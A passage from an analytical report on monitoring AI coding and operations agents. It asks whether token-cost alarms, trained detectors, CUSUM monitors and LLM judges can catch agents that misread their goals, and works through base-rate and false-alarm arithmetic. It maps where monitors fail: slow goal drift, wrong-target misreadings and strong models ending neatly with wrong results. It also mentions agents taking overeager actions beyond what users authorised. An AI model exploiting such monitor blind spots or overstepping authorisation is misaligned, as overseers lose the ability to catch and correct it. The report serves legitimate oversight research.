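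Tasks that consume more also vary more in absolute terms. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the spread between runs grew almost in proportion to their average consumption, and the wording of the task had no measurable effect on the spread. An alarm threshold should therefore be a multiple of the task's typical consumption rather than a fixed number of tokens. An extra 50,000 tokens might be ordinary for a large repair but very unusual for a small one.

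### Predicting the cost of a new task

A multiple of typical consumption is only useful if somebody knows what is typical, and that varies widely between tasks. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more per run than the one that used the fewest.

Expert estimates of how long a problem would take a professional developer only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. The Kendall correlation between the two, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.32. Ignoring ties, this means that the problem with the longer estimate also used more tokens in about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour.

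The models also forecast their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and estimate its token use without attempting the repair. The forecasts were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best. An operator could correct for the low bias, but a linear prediction with a correlation of 0.39 explains only 15% of the variance and reduces the typical error by 8%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a forecast cost about a third as much as the task itself, and with two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much as the task.

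A forecast can improve once the run has started, since the early steps give some idea of the size of the job. *TokenCast* makes such forecasts as ranges. Its ranges scored better than the ones agents gave for themselves because they were wider, so fewer of the actual totals fell outside them. But a misreading that raises consumption moderately will fit inside a wide range. The forecast also adapts to whatever the agent is doing, so if an agent starts rebuilding a whole test system, the forecast will rise and the run will look normal.

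### What failed runs cost

Failed runs often use more resources than successful ones, which may seem to support an alarm based on resource use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that each required edits in at least two separate places. A repair counted as successful if all the tests passed afterwards.

| Agent | Average cost of a successful repair | Average cost of a failed repair | Ratio |
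|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | $0.49 | $0.62 | 1.3 |
| Codex | $0.17 | $0.30 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code | $1.88 | $3.69 | 2.0 |
| Gemini-cli | $0.37 | $2.02 | 5.4 |

The agents failed in different ways. In Gemini-cli's failed runs, edits rose from 26% to 43% of its commands and tests fell from 23% to 18%. Claude Code edited less and searched more in its failed runs.

These ratios compare runs on different bugs, and the bugs that agents failed to fix tended to be more complex. Even successful repairs of these bugs would probably have used more resources than average. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking each model's four runs on the same problem by resource use. Accuracy rose slightly from the lowest-use run to the next and then levelled off. The higher-use runs viewed and edited the same files more often, but they weren't clearly more likely to fail. Much of the extra consumption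 in failed runs therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the task.

The relationship between consumption and success can even reverse from one agent to another. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined 40 runs from each of three agents. RepairAgent averaged 40 steps in failed runs and 22 in successful ones. For OpenHands, which Bai and colleagues also used, successful runs consumed more input tokens than failed ones.

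Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVOCODE-BENCH*, tested 13 agents on software projects whose requirements changed over 5 to 15 rounds. They compared passing and failing attempts at the same round because later rounds involve longer histories. Failing attempts produced 1.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones in round 1 (based on 723 failures) and 3.1 times as many in round 6 (based on only 54). Shen and colleagues caution that code left in a bad state by earlier rounds could cause both the failure and the extra effort.

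In a third benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), average token use by contrast didn't predict success. Agents had to diagnose and repair 90 faults in running computer systems. The paper compared four pairings of agent and model, each with and without unrelated background disturbances. Codex used 1.98 million tokens per run and fully succeeded 53% of the time without disturbances, while a specialised agent called Stratus used 0.81 million and succeeded 55% of the time. Because these are averages for whole configurations, they don't show whether a given agent fails more often on runs that use more tokens.

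### Why struggling differs from misreading

Most of these failures involved agents struggling with a task they had apparently understood. In the multi-hunk study, an agent could run the tests and see that the bug was still there, so it kept trying. An agent that has confidently misread a request gets no such feedback, because its own checks pass when it finishes the wrong task, and it stops. The extra resources used in failed repairs are therefore poor evidence that misreadings also raise consumption.

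Some of the failures that Shen and colleagues recorded may have been misreadings. They put 87–90% of failures under "missed active requirement", which could cover requirements the agent misunderstood as well as ones it couldn't meet, and doesn't separate the two. Their tests ran only after the agent had finished, so an agent could treat a failed task as complete. That might help explain why failing attempts in round 1 used only 10% more output tokens.

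The wrong diagnoses that Clark and colleagues describe are a closer parallel. Agents often settled on the first plausible anomaly they found. In one problem, part of an online shop lacked a required setting, but Stratus focused on another part with a low memory limit and never inspected the faulty one. The agent had the right overall goal but worked on the wrong part of the shop.

How much extra work a wrong diagnosis caused depended on the model and on whether there were background disturbances. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no disturbances, Stratus made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. With disturbances, the averages were 1.61 and 1.55. With Kimi K2.5, they were 1.90 and 1.79 without disturbances, and with disturbances Stratus made slightly fewer attempts after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one. Even the large increase occurred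 in a setting where the agent could see that the fault persisted, and an agent that had misread its request wouldn't get that feedback.

### An illustrative threshold

This example assumes that resource use across repeated runs follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a quantity that varies by multiples. The example is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how resource use is distributed across runs in which the agent misreads its goal.

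Four random values from a bell curve span 2.06 standard deviations on average. If the most expensive of four runs costs twice as much as the cheapest, the standard deviation of the log cost is:

σ = ln 2 / 2.06 ≈ 0.34

One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold as a multiple of the typical cost is therefore:

e^(2.33 × 0.34) ≈ 2.2

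Now suppose that a misreading multiplies the cost by m and leaves the spread unchanged. With Φ(x) as the share of a standard bell curve below x, the alarm catches this share of misread runs:

detection rate = 1 − Φ((ln 2.2 − ln m) / 0.34)

The alarm catches about 6% of misread runs if the misreading raises consumption by 30%, about 39% if it doubles consumption, and 99% if it makes consumption five times as high. The ten-run figures from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* give a similar spread, about 0.30, which would lower the threshold to 2.0 and raise the detection rate for doubled consumption to 50%.

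An operator could catch more misreadings by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold falls to about 1.5 times typical consumption, and the alarm catches 31% of the misreadings that raise consumption by 30% and 78% of those that double it. The second result is close to the limit set by total variation distance for a shift of that size, so no rule based on the same totals could do much better.

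The bell curve may also understate how often large differences occur. With a spread of 0.34, a 30-fold difference within a group of four runs would span about ten standard deviations, which would almost never happen in the 4,000 groups that Bai and colleagues collected. If those two runs did use the same model, consumption must sometimes vary far more than in the example, and a threshold of 2.2 could produce more than 1% false alarms.

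### When the typical cost is unknown

The example assumes that the operator knows exactly how much the task uses on average. An average estimated from n earlier runs has some error, which increases the effective spread from σ to σ√(1 + 1/n).

For a task that nobody has run before, the operator may know only how much tasks consume in general. Bouzenia and Pradel report that OpenHands used an average of 1.2 million tokens across its 40 tasks, with a median of 900,000. In a log-normal distribution, the average divided by the median is e^(σ²/2), so these figures imply a spread (σ) of about 0.76. This is a rough estimate, since about three quarters of the runs had failed.

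| What the operator knows | Spread | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Detected if cost rises 30% | Detected if cost doubles | Detected if cost is five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's true typical cost | 0.34 | 2.2 times | 6% | 39% | 99% |
| Four earlier runs of the task | 0.38 | 2.4 times | 5% | 31% | 97% |
| One earlier run of the task | 0.48 | 3.0 times | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| Only the typical cost of all tasks | 0.76 | 5.8 times | 2% | 8% | 42% |

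Four earlier runs of the same task are nearly as useful for monitoring as perfect knowledge of its normal token use, but a new task is much harder to monitor. An agent could use five times the tokens it needed on a new task, and the alarm would still miss it more than half the time.

When a job is repeated, an operator can also monitor total consumption across runs. For ten similar runs, the total varies by only about 11%. If one run uses twice as much as it should, it adds 10% to the total, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation. But if the agent misreads a standing instruction and every run uses 30% more, an alarm on the total would catch about 60% of such batches, compared with 6% for an alarm on a single run.

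### When the baseline moves

These calculations also assume that typical consumption stays the same, but a new model can change it within days. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) followed the token use of 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks. A new model arrived during the study and accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks. In the weeks when engineers used that model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits (saved sets of code changes). Some of that increase may have come from engineers giving the new model bigger jobs.

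If the typical cost of a run rose by 45% and the threshold stayed the same, the false-alarm rate in the example would rise from 1% to 11%. A drop in cost would be harder to notice because the alarm would go off less often. If a new model cut the typical cost by a factor of 1.45, the alarm would catch only about 9% of the misreadings that double the cost, down from 39%.

Switching between existing models can change consumption just as much. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues found that the gap persisted on the 230 problems that every model solved, so some models getting stuck more often doesn't explain it.

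The program around the model also affects how many tokens an agent uses. Clark and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both Stratus and Claude Code, and Claude Code used 1.81 times as many tokens. Stratus filters the monitoring data before the model reads it, while Claude Code passes on much more of it. Under the example's assumptions, an operator who moved from Stratus to Claude Code and kept the old threshold would get false alarms on about 29% of runs.

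Changes to the prompt add up over a run. An extra 2,000 tokens of standing instructions add 100,000 input tokens to a run of 50 calls, even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

Caching can make a token count misleading even when the agent does the same work. In the study by Nashid and colleagues, Claude Code's failed repairs used 69% fewer new input tokens than its successful ones but cost almost twice as much. The failed runs read more than twice as many tokens from the cache, which the log recorded separately. An alarm based only on new input tokens would have registered unusually low usage for the more expensive runs.

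Changes to tools can also have surprising effects. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results to save money. Costs instead rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to recover what had been removed. An alarm based on tokens and one based on cost could have given opposite signals.

An agent's normal consumption can depend on the material it works on. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Average input tokens for a task differed by as much as 47% between the two versions, and neither version consistently used fewer. Some of that difference is chance, but tidying code could plausibly change how much a team's agents consume.

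Figures for each user can't replace a baseline for each task. In weeks when JetBrains engineers made similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Comparing engineers with their own past is more sensible, but the available measures of their work explained only 13% of the week-to-week variation. A single run in which the agent misread its goal would be very hard to find in those totals.

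An operator therefore needs a separate baseline for each combination of model, agent program, prompt and tools, and has to rebuild it after a substantial change. Trained detectors have a similar problem with agents they weren't trained on. At JetBrains, a new model came to account for nearly half of all spending within two weeks, so a baseline built on the two to four weeks of data that AWS recommends could be out of date by the time it was ready.

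## How well do existing detectors find agents that pursue the wrong goal?

Pathak and colleagues at IBM trained a detector of silent failures on 16 features from each run's log, and it classified 98% of its test runs correctly. But most of the faults it caught involved repeated calls or errors, and the few it missed look a lot like cases where an agent quietly misreads its goal.

### The IBM study

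Pathak and colleagues collected runs from two systems, each made up of several cooperating agents. One answers questions about the stock market and the other does research and writes documents. To get varied behaviour, the researchers changed the user's question, the model and the standing instructions. They used 70% of the runs for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. These are some of the accuracies:

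| Method | What it learns from | Stock-market system | Research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | Runs labelled normal or faulty | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD (a boundary around normal runs) | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means (groups of similar runs) | Unlabelled runs | 85.3% | 83.0% |

More than 60% of the runs in each dataset were faulty, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 62% on the first and 64% on the second.

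The paper lists 4,275 runs in the stock-market dataset, but the 1,804 normal and 2,921 faulty runs add up to 4,725. Multiplying the 525 questions by three types of instructions and three models also gives 4,725, so 4,275 probably has two digits swapped.

A run counted as faulty if it contained an error, departed from the sequence of agents and tools that an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. The rule about repeated calls is very strict, since an agent comparing two share prices may need to call the same tool twice. It also makes faulty runs easier to detect, because the detector's inputs include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. When the total is larger, something has probably run twice, so subtracting one from the other gives part of the label.

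Counts of tools, agents and steps were the most influential features in both XGBoost and SVDD. Total duration mattered less, and the paper doesn't list any token count among the leading features. The influence of call counts isn't surprising, since repeated calls were built into the labels.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 faulty stock-market runs in the test, and SVDD missed the same 13 plus three more. The missed runs tended to follow short, wrong paths without repeats or errors, and their feature values were close to normal. An agent that confidently does the wrong task would probably leave a similar record.

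The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often XGBoost missed runs whose only fault was a wrong path. Repeated calls appeared in 1,484 runs and errors in 1,245, with some overlap. That leaves between 192 and 1,437 faulty runs with only a wrong path, or about 29 to 216 in the test set. If all 13 missed runs had only this fault, XGBoost missed between 6% and 45% of such runs, compared with 3% of all faulty runs.

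An agent can follow the expected path and still pursue the wrong goal. If a user asks for one company's share price and the agent looks up another's, it calls the expected tool, so the run would presumably be labeled normal.

The evaluation in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract figures from datasheets, is similarly circular. The researchers planted 50 silent failures by withholding tools for navigation or cross-checking. Their detector checks for the use of those same tools, and it found all 50. They acknowledge that this result holds "by construction" and doesn't extend to silent failures in general.

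### Resource features on their own

No test has used resource features alone to find misread goals. The closest experiments use the length of a run to predict failures of every kind. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

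In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), run length alone scored 0.659 on runs by a coding agent, while the pattern of actions scored 0.790. Adding length to the pattern didn't improve the score. The paper sorts the failed runs into two groups. The first, with 44% of the failures, averaged 99 steps, and the agent was stuck in a loop of edits. The second, with the other 56%, averaged 29 steps and ended with the agent submitting its work as usual. An alarm for long runs would miss most of the second group.

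The relationship between length and failure can also reverse between kinds of work. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested failure detectors on 660 runs by a customer-service agent. Step count scored 0.716 overall, and transcript length scored 0.640. Failed runs tended to be longer on airline tasks, where transcript length scored 0.740, but slightly shorter on retail tasks, where it scored 0.456. A transcript-length alarm set on airline runs would therefore have done slightly worse than chance on retail runs.

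Most failures in that study were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing and often passed the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif point out that an omission barely changes a run's overall pattern. Their best single detector, which uses the model's internal activity, scored 0.787 overall but only 0.624 on failures without tool errors.

Length can also predict failure because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software bugs that an agent tried to fix ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the attempts themselves, and gives all those at the harder bug one high score and all those at the easier bug one low score, gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts.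 For either bug alone, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

They then tested a predictor that uses little more than the number of tokens and turns so far, on data from a coding model that had attempted 500 tasks ten times each. Across different tasks, it ranked runs better than a predictor that read the model's internal activity. Between attempts at the same task, it scored 0.502–0.503, practically the same as guessing. Only about 0.07% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between attempts at the same task, so a high overall score could easily hide this weakness.

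The simple predictor saw at most the first ten turns. On complete runs, a fuller set of features, including repetition and error messages, reached 0.656 among attempts at the same task. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that attempts that used more resources on a given problem were not clearly more likely to fail. High resource use on a new request mostly reflects how hard the task is and is weak evidence that the particular attempt is going wrong.

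Some tests make early detection look easier than it is. Researchers may check a detector a quarter of the way through each run, but nobody knows where that point is until the run has ended. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the detector from *Automata from Agent Traces*, it scored 0.630 at the quarter mark but 0.566 at a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Much of the difference came from information about the run's final length leaking into the test.

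They also replayed recorded runs to see when stopping suspicious ones early would free enough tokens to solve more tasks overall. On the ten-attempt data, a monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.84–0.93 when comparing runs of the same task, depending on the token budget. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50–0.55.

### Watching for a change during a run

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, looks for the moment when a run starts to go wrong. The basic monitor works in four stages:

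1. Software converts each step into 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarise the text, four measure how confident the model was in its words, and seven describe the action, including how long it took, how much output it produced and whether it caused an error.
2. A small neural network, fitted only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far.
3. The prediction errors feed a CUSUM, the running sum that NIST's building tool also uses. Text, confidence and action data each have their own sum, and the monitor watches the highest.
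4. The alarm goes off when that sum passes a limit, which Dubey sets so that only a small share of healthy runs, typically 5%, should exceed it.

Only two of the 43 numbers, time taken and output length, measure resource use. Dubey leaves time taken out of the version intended for real use because it varies with the machine. The results therefore show how well a monitor works when it can read the agent's text, and a monitor limited to resource data would probably do worse.

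Dubey tested several versions on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, many with faults planted partway through. The main monitor's detection rates varied widely between datasets:

| Planted fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent starts repeating itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| The agent's goal changes abruptly | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
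| A tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The result for abrupt goal changes is encouraging, but none of the monitors of this type that Dubey tested detected slow goal drift. When the goal shifts a little at each step, the next step is always close to the network's prediction, so even a CUSUM, which is good at adding up small deviations, has very little to add up.

The last row is the closest to a wrong-target misreading, although the agent hasn't misread anything. The tool supplies the wrong document, and the agent performs its usual steps on it. The monitor caught at most a fifth of these cases. Dubey later added features that check the content of tool results, including whether they match the query. These raised detection of wrong or corrupted content from 27% to 58%, but required reading even more text.

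The monitor did worse on failures that nobody had planted. It caught 54% of them and flagged 17% of healthy runs (11 of 63). When Dubey made the model's output more random, the monitor caught 40% of the failures and flagged 16% of healthy runs. Many of these failures were arithmetic mistakes, so the figures don't measure how often the monitor detects misread goals.

A CUSUM also needs time to build up. Dubey tried the monitor on 1,882 runs collected by another project. It ranked the runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of the failures when the false-alarm rate was capped at 5%. In 61% of the failed runs, the agent finished within three steps of the fault. Only 6.9% had nine or more steps left after the fault, and the monitor caught 51% of those.

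Dubey fitted the monitor on runs by Qwen 2.5, then applied it to the same kind of work by Llama 3.1, a model of similar size. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.527, close to chance, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Even a monitor that relies mostly on text therefore needs a new baseline when the model changes.

### Drift during a run and misreading from the start

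Dubey defines a faulty run as one that begins normally and changes at some later step. Goal drift fits this definition, but a misread goal is present from the first step, so a detector that looks for a change during the run would miss it.

In this invented example, each run has 20 steps, and the figures show how many new tokens each step adds:

| Run | Steps 1–10 | Steps 11–20 | Change during the run | Total compared with healthy runs |
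|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2,000 | 2,000 | None | Same |
| Goal drifts at step 11 | 2,000 | 3,000 | +50% | +25% |
| Misread from step 1, more work | 3,000 | 3,000 | None | +50% |
| Misread from step 1, same work | 2,000 | 2,000 | None | Same |

The agent in the third row uses more resources than the one that drifts, but at a constant rate, so only a comparison with other runs would reveal the excess. Even then, if repeated runs vary as much as in the earlier threshold example, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 13% of runs that use 50% more than normal. A resource alarm would catch the agent in the fourth row only by chance.

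Dubey's network learns from other runs, so it could still flag a first step unlike any in those runs. But when an agent misreads its goal, its steps are usually ordinary, and each one follows naturally from the last.

Most failed runs probably go well for longer than runs in which the agent misreads its goal. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 failed coding runs and estimates when each became a failure, partly by letting the agent continue from different points. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and only four runs became failures within the first five steps. A detector tuned on failures like these would be fitted to runs that start well.

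A change in behaviour can also be what the user wanted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent spends 15 steps trying to maximise profit and is then told to minimise emissions for the next 10. Models in the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families consistently switched right away, while some others did not. An alarm that reacts to changes in behaviour would be more likely to flag the agents that followed the new instruction than those that kept following the old one. The researchers could tell the two groups apart because they knew which goal each agent was supposed to have at each step.

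A detector that uses only resource data must compare a run with others that had the right goal. Repeating the request may not produce any such runs, because the agent may misread the request the same way every time.

### Detectors that read the work

A detector that reads text can also compare the agent's work with the request. Most existing detectors read some kind of text. *TraceAegis* (2025) was designed to need as little information as possible, so it doesn't require the agent's instructions or reasoning. It still reads each tool's inputs and outputs, and the order of the calls.

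*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) is the most direct attempt to match an agent's plan to its task. The detector is trained to convert a request and a plan into two sets of numbers that are close together when the plan suits the request. In principle, it could therefore flag a misreading before the agent acts. On test sets with similar numbers of good and faulty plans, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.88–0.94.

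Advani created the faulty plans by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good ones. One good plan for a phone customer had four steps, including checking roaming charges and upgrading a phone. The faulty version kept all four and added a search for new apps and a check for tower maintenance. This resembles an over-scope misreading. The added steps also make the plan longer, so a simple step counter might have caught some of these cases. It wouldn't catch a wrong-target misreading, which adds no steps.

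Trajectory Guard was trained to recognise mismatches by comparing requests with plans for other tasks in its training data. A plan to upgrade a phone is very different from a plan to play music, but plans to summarise the July–September and August–October complaints are nearly identical. The detector caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but neither included healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate there could not be measured.

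Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model to detect faults by reading the instruction and everything the agent did. On test data that was half faulty, it had a precision of 82.9% and a detection rate of 82.5%, compared with a detection rate of 69.0% for the same model without this training. TrajAD could also detect a misreading at the first step, since it sees the instruction, but it had few early faults to learn from. Liu and colleagues planted most faults in the middle of runs so that the model would have to consider the wider context.

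About a third of the planted faults were wasted effort in runs that still achieved their goal, such as an agent cleaning the same object twice in a simulated home. A resource alarm might catch some of these too, but they aren't misreadings of the goal. In another group, the agent carries on after the task is finished, which is closer to over-scope.

PrefixGuard (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns from how earlier runs ended, so nobody has to label individual steps. As a run proceeds, it estimates the risk of failure from each action, the tool's inputs and the result. The researchers tested it on four benchmarks that cover web browsing, customer service and computer work. With a threshold meant to give false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

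Huang and colleagues also tested a much simpler detector that counts the agent's actions by type. On three of the four benchmarks, it caught most of the failed runs, but typically just before they ended. Such late alarms would not prevent damage, though they could help someone decide which finished runs to check. The researchers did not test either detector on new tasks or new agents, so both may have benefited from learning which tasks usually fail. The results therefore don't show how well the detectors recognise a bad attempt at a given task.

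In one PrefixGuard example, a shop's customer wanted to exchange boots and make a return, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. One agent correctly did the exchange first and then dealt with the return. Another tried the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Both agents broke the same rule about order status, and PrefixGuard's simplified map of the run put both violations in the same state. Token totals probably wouldn't have distinguished the runs either, because the agents took similar actions in a different sequence.

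*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method called OAT, which uses only about 100 successful runs to learn how a language model's internal activity normally develops during a run. OAT then looks for steps that depart from this pattern. It located faulty steps better than GPT-4o did, with an F1 score of about 0.43 compared with 0.21. But it examines runs already known to have failed, so an operator would first have to discover by other means that the agent had misread its goal.

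| Detector | What it reads | What it learns from | Chance of noticing a misreading at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Tokens, times, paths and prompts | Labelled runs, or normal runs only | Only if the run's features look unusual |
| Dubey | Text, model confidence and action data | Healthy runs | Only if the steps look unusual |
| Huang and colleagues | Actions, tool inputs and results | Final outcomes | Possible if similar runs failed in training |
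| Liu and colleagues | The instruction and the whole run | Normal runs and planted faults | Possible, but few training faults were that early |
| Advani | The request and the plan | Requests paired with good plans | Possible if the plan is clearly wrong for the request |
| Yeh and colleagues | The model's internal activity | Successful runs | None, because it starts from a known failure |

Better detectors would need better examples of misread goals, which are hard to label. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, instructs annotators to prefer the label "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's objective. This sensibly avoids penalising normal intermediate steps. However, an agent that quietly misreads its goal takes mostly plausible actions, so a detector trained on these labels could learn to miss many such misreadings.

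### Results with stronger models

The models in these experiments are far weaker than those in use in late 2026. Pathak and colleagues used GPT-4o and two open models, one with only 8 billion parameters. Dubey mostly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent that Naagarajan and Streif tested failed about 90% of its runs.

Stronger models seem to make failures harder to detect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models on the same benchmark and measured how well a detector could tell failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, no better than guessing. The pattern also appeared within the Llama family, where the score after ten turns fell from 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. These models differ in more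 than ability, so the comparison doesn't prove that ability is the cause. Plausibly, though, weak agents often flounder visibly when they fail, while strong ones more often finish neatly with the wrong result.

They also retested Dubey's monitor on 67,074 coding runs by Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters. Over the first thirty steps, the monitor's AUROC across all tasks was between 0.44 and 0.55. It did slightly better later in the runs, but still scored only 0.55–0.57 when comparing attempts at the same task.

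## How many alarms would point to a real misreading?

Dubey's monitor caught 54% of the failures that nobody had planted and gave false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. At those rates, about 26% of alarms would be real if one run in ten were faulty, but only about 3% if one in a hundred were.

These figures follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for working backwards from a piece of evidence to the chance of what might have caused it. Let p be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Real alarms then make up a share pd of all runs, and false alarms make up (1 − p)f, so:

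precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If one run in ten is faulty, the share of alarms that point to a faulty run is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.153), or 26%. The table applies the same rates to a company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day. It includes base rates of 5% and 23%, the rough figures from the retail test and the operations benchmark.

| Share of runs misread | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms would be real |
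|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 1,683 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 270 | 1,615 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 540 | 1,530 | 26% | 6.0% |
| 23% | 1,242 | 1,309 | 49% | 16% |

At a base rate of 1%, spending five minutes on each alarm would take 145 hours of work a day and find 54 misreadings. The number of alarms rises by less than half from the lowest base rate to the highest, so an operator can't easily tell from that number whether misreadings are common.

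The test included only 63 healthy runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. If agents misread their goals in 10% of runs, between 17% and 37% of alarms would point to a real misreading, depending on the false-alarm rate.

More importantly, these rates are for a monitor that reads text and detects failures in general. An alarm based only on resource use would probably do worse at detecting misread goals. For misreadings that don't change resource use, its precision would be no higher than the base rate.

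### The same problem in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. If a detector catches every attack and gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms will be real attacks. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms will be real. Better detection can't raise that share, because the detector already catches every attack.

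Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be. In the published tests that Axelsson compared, the detectors most similar to a resource alarm were those that looked for unusual behaviour, and their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high.

Misreadings are much more common than attacks were in that office. Even a base rate of 1% is 500 times the rate of attacks there, so an agent monitor can tolerate far more false alarms. But it may not be enough for half the alarms to be real. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggesting that most operators would have completely lost faith in an alarm that was false half the time.

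### Raising the limit

An operator can reduce false alarms by reacting only to larger deviations, but the alarm will then miss more misreadings. The last column of the table is optimistic because it keeps the detection rate at 54%.

AWS recommends a warning at two standard deviations from the baseline and a critical alert at three. In the earlier example of repeated runs, where the logarithm of cost had a standard deviation of 0.34, these limits are about 2.0 and 2.8 times the typical cost. If 100 of the company's 10,000 runs are misreadings and each misreading doubles the cost, the warning catches 52 of them and raises 225 false alarms, so 19% of its alarms are real. The critical alert catches only 17 misreadings but raises only 13 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are real.

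That result depends on two generous assumptions, that every misreading doubles the cost and that the costs of healthy runs follow a bell curve. If 60 of the misreadings leave the cost unchanged, the higher limit catches about 7 and precision falls to 34%. Healthy runs may also exceed the higher limit more often than a bell curve predicts. If 0.5% of them did, instead of 0.13%, there would be about 50 false alarms, and precision would be about 25% even if every misreading doubled the cost.

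### Adding a second check

A language model could also act as a judge, reading only the runs that the first alarm flags. A judge in Dubey's experiments flagged 54.8% of faulty cases and 5.2% of healthy ones. At a base rate of 1%, the first alarm would send it 54 misread runs and 1,683 healthy ones. If the alarm and the judge make errors independently, the judge would flag about 30 of the misread runs and 88 of the healthy ones. Precision would rise from 3% to about 25%, and people would review 118 runs instead of 1,737, but the company would miss 70 misreadings a day instead of 46.

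The alarm's and the judge's errors may well be correlated. A healthy run with an unusual number of retries might look suspicious to both. In the extreme case, the alarm has already flagged every healthy run that the judge would flag. The judge would then let through 515 false alarms instead of 88, and precision would be about 5%.

The alarm and the judge can also catch different faults. Dubey's judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted-data cases. If two detectors specialise like this, requiring both to flag a case misses many of the faults that each can find. With the detection rates above, as few as 9 of the 100 misreadings might set off both.

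A judge may also share the agent's mistake, for instance by settling on the same wrong dates for "last quarter".

A second check can help a great deal even when its errors overlap with the first one's, as long as it is more accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on its coding agent's actions. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step.

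| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Overeager actions go further than the user would approve, so they overlap with over-scope misreadings. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed.

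In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

### Waiting for more evidence

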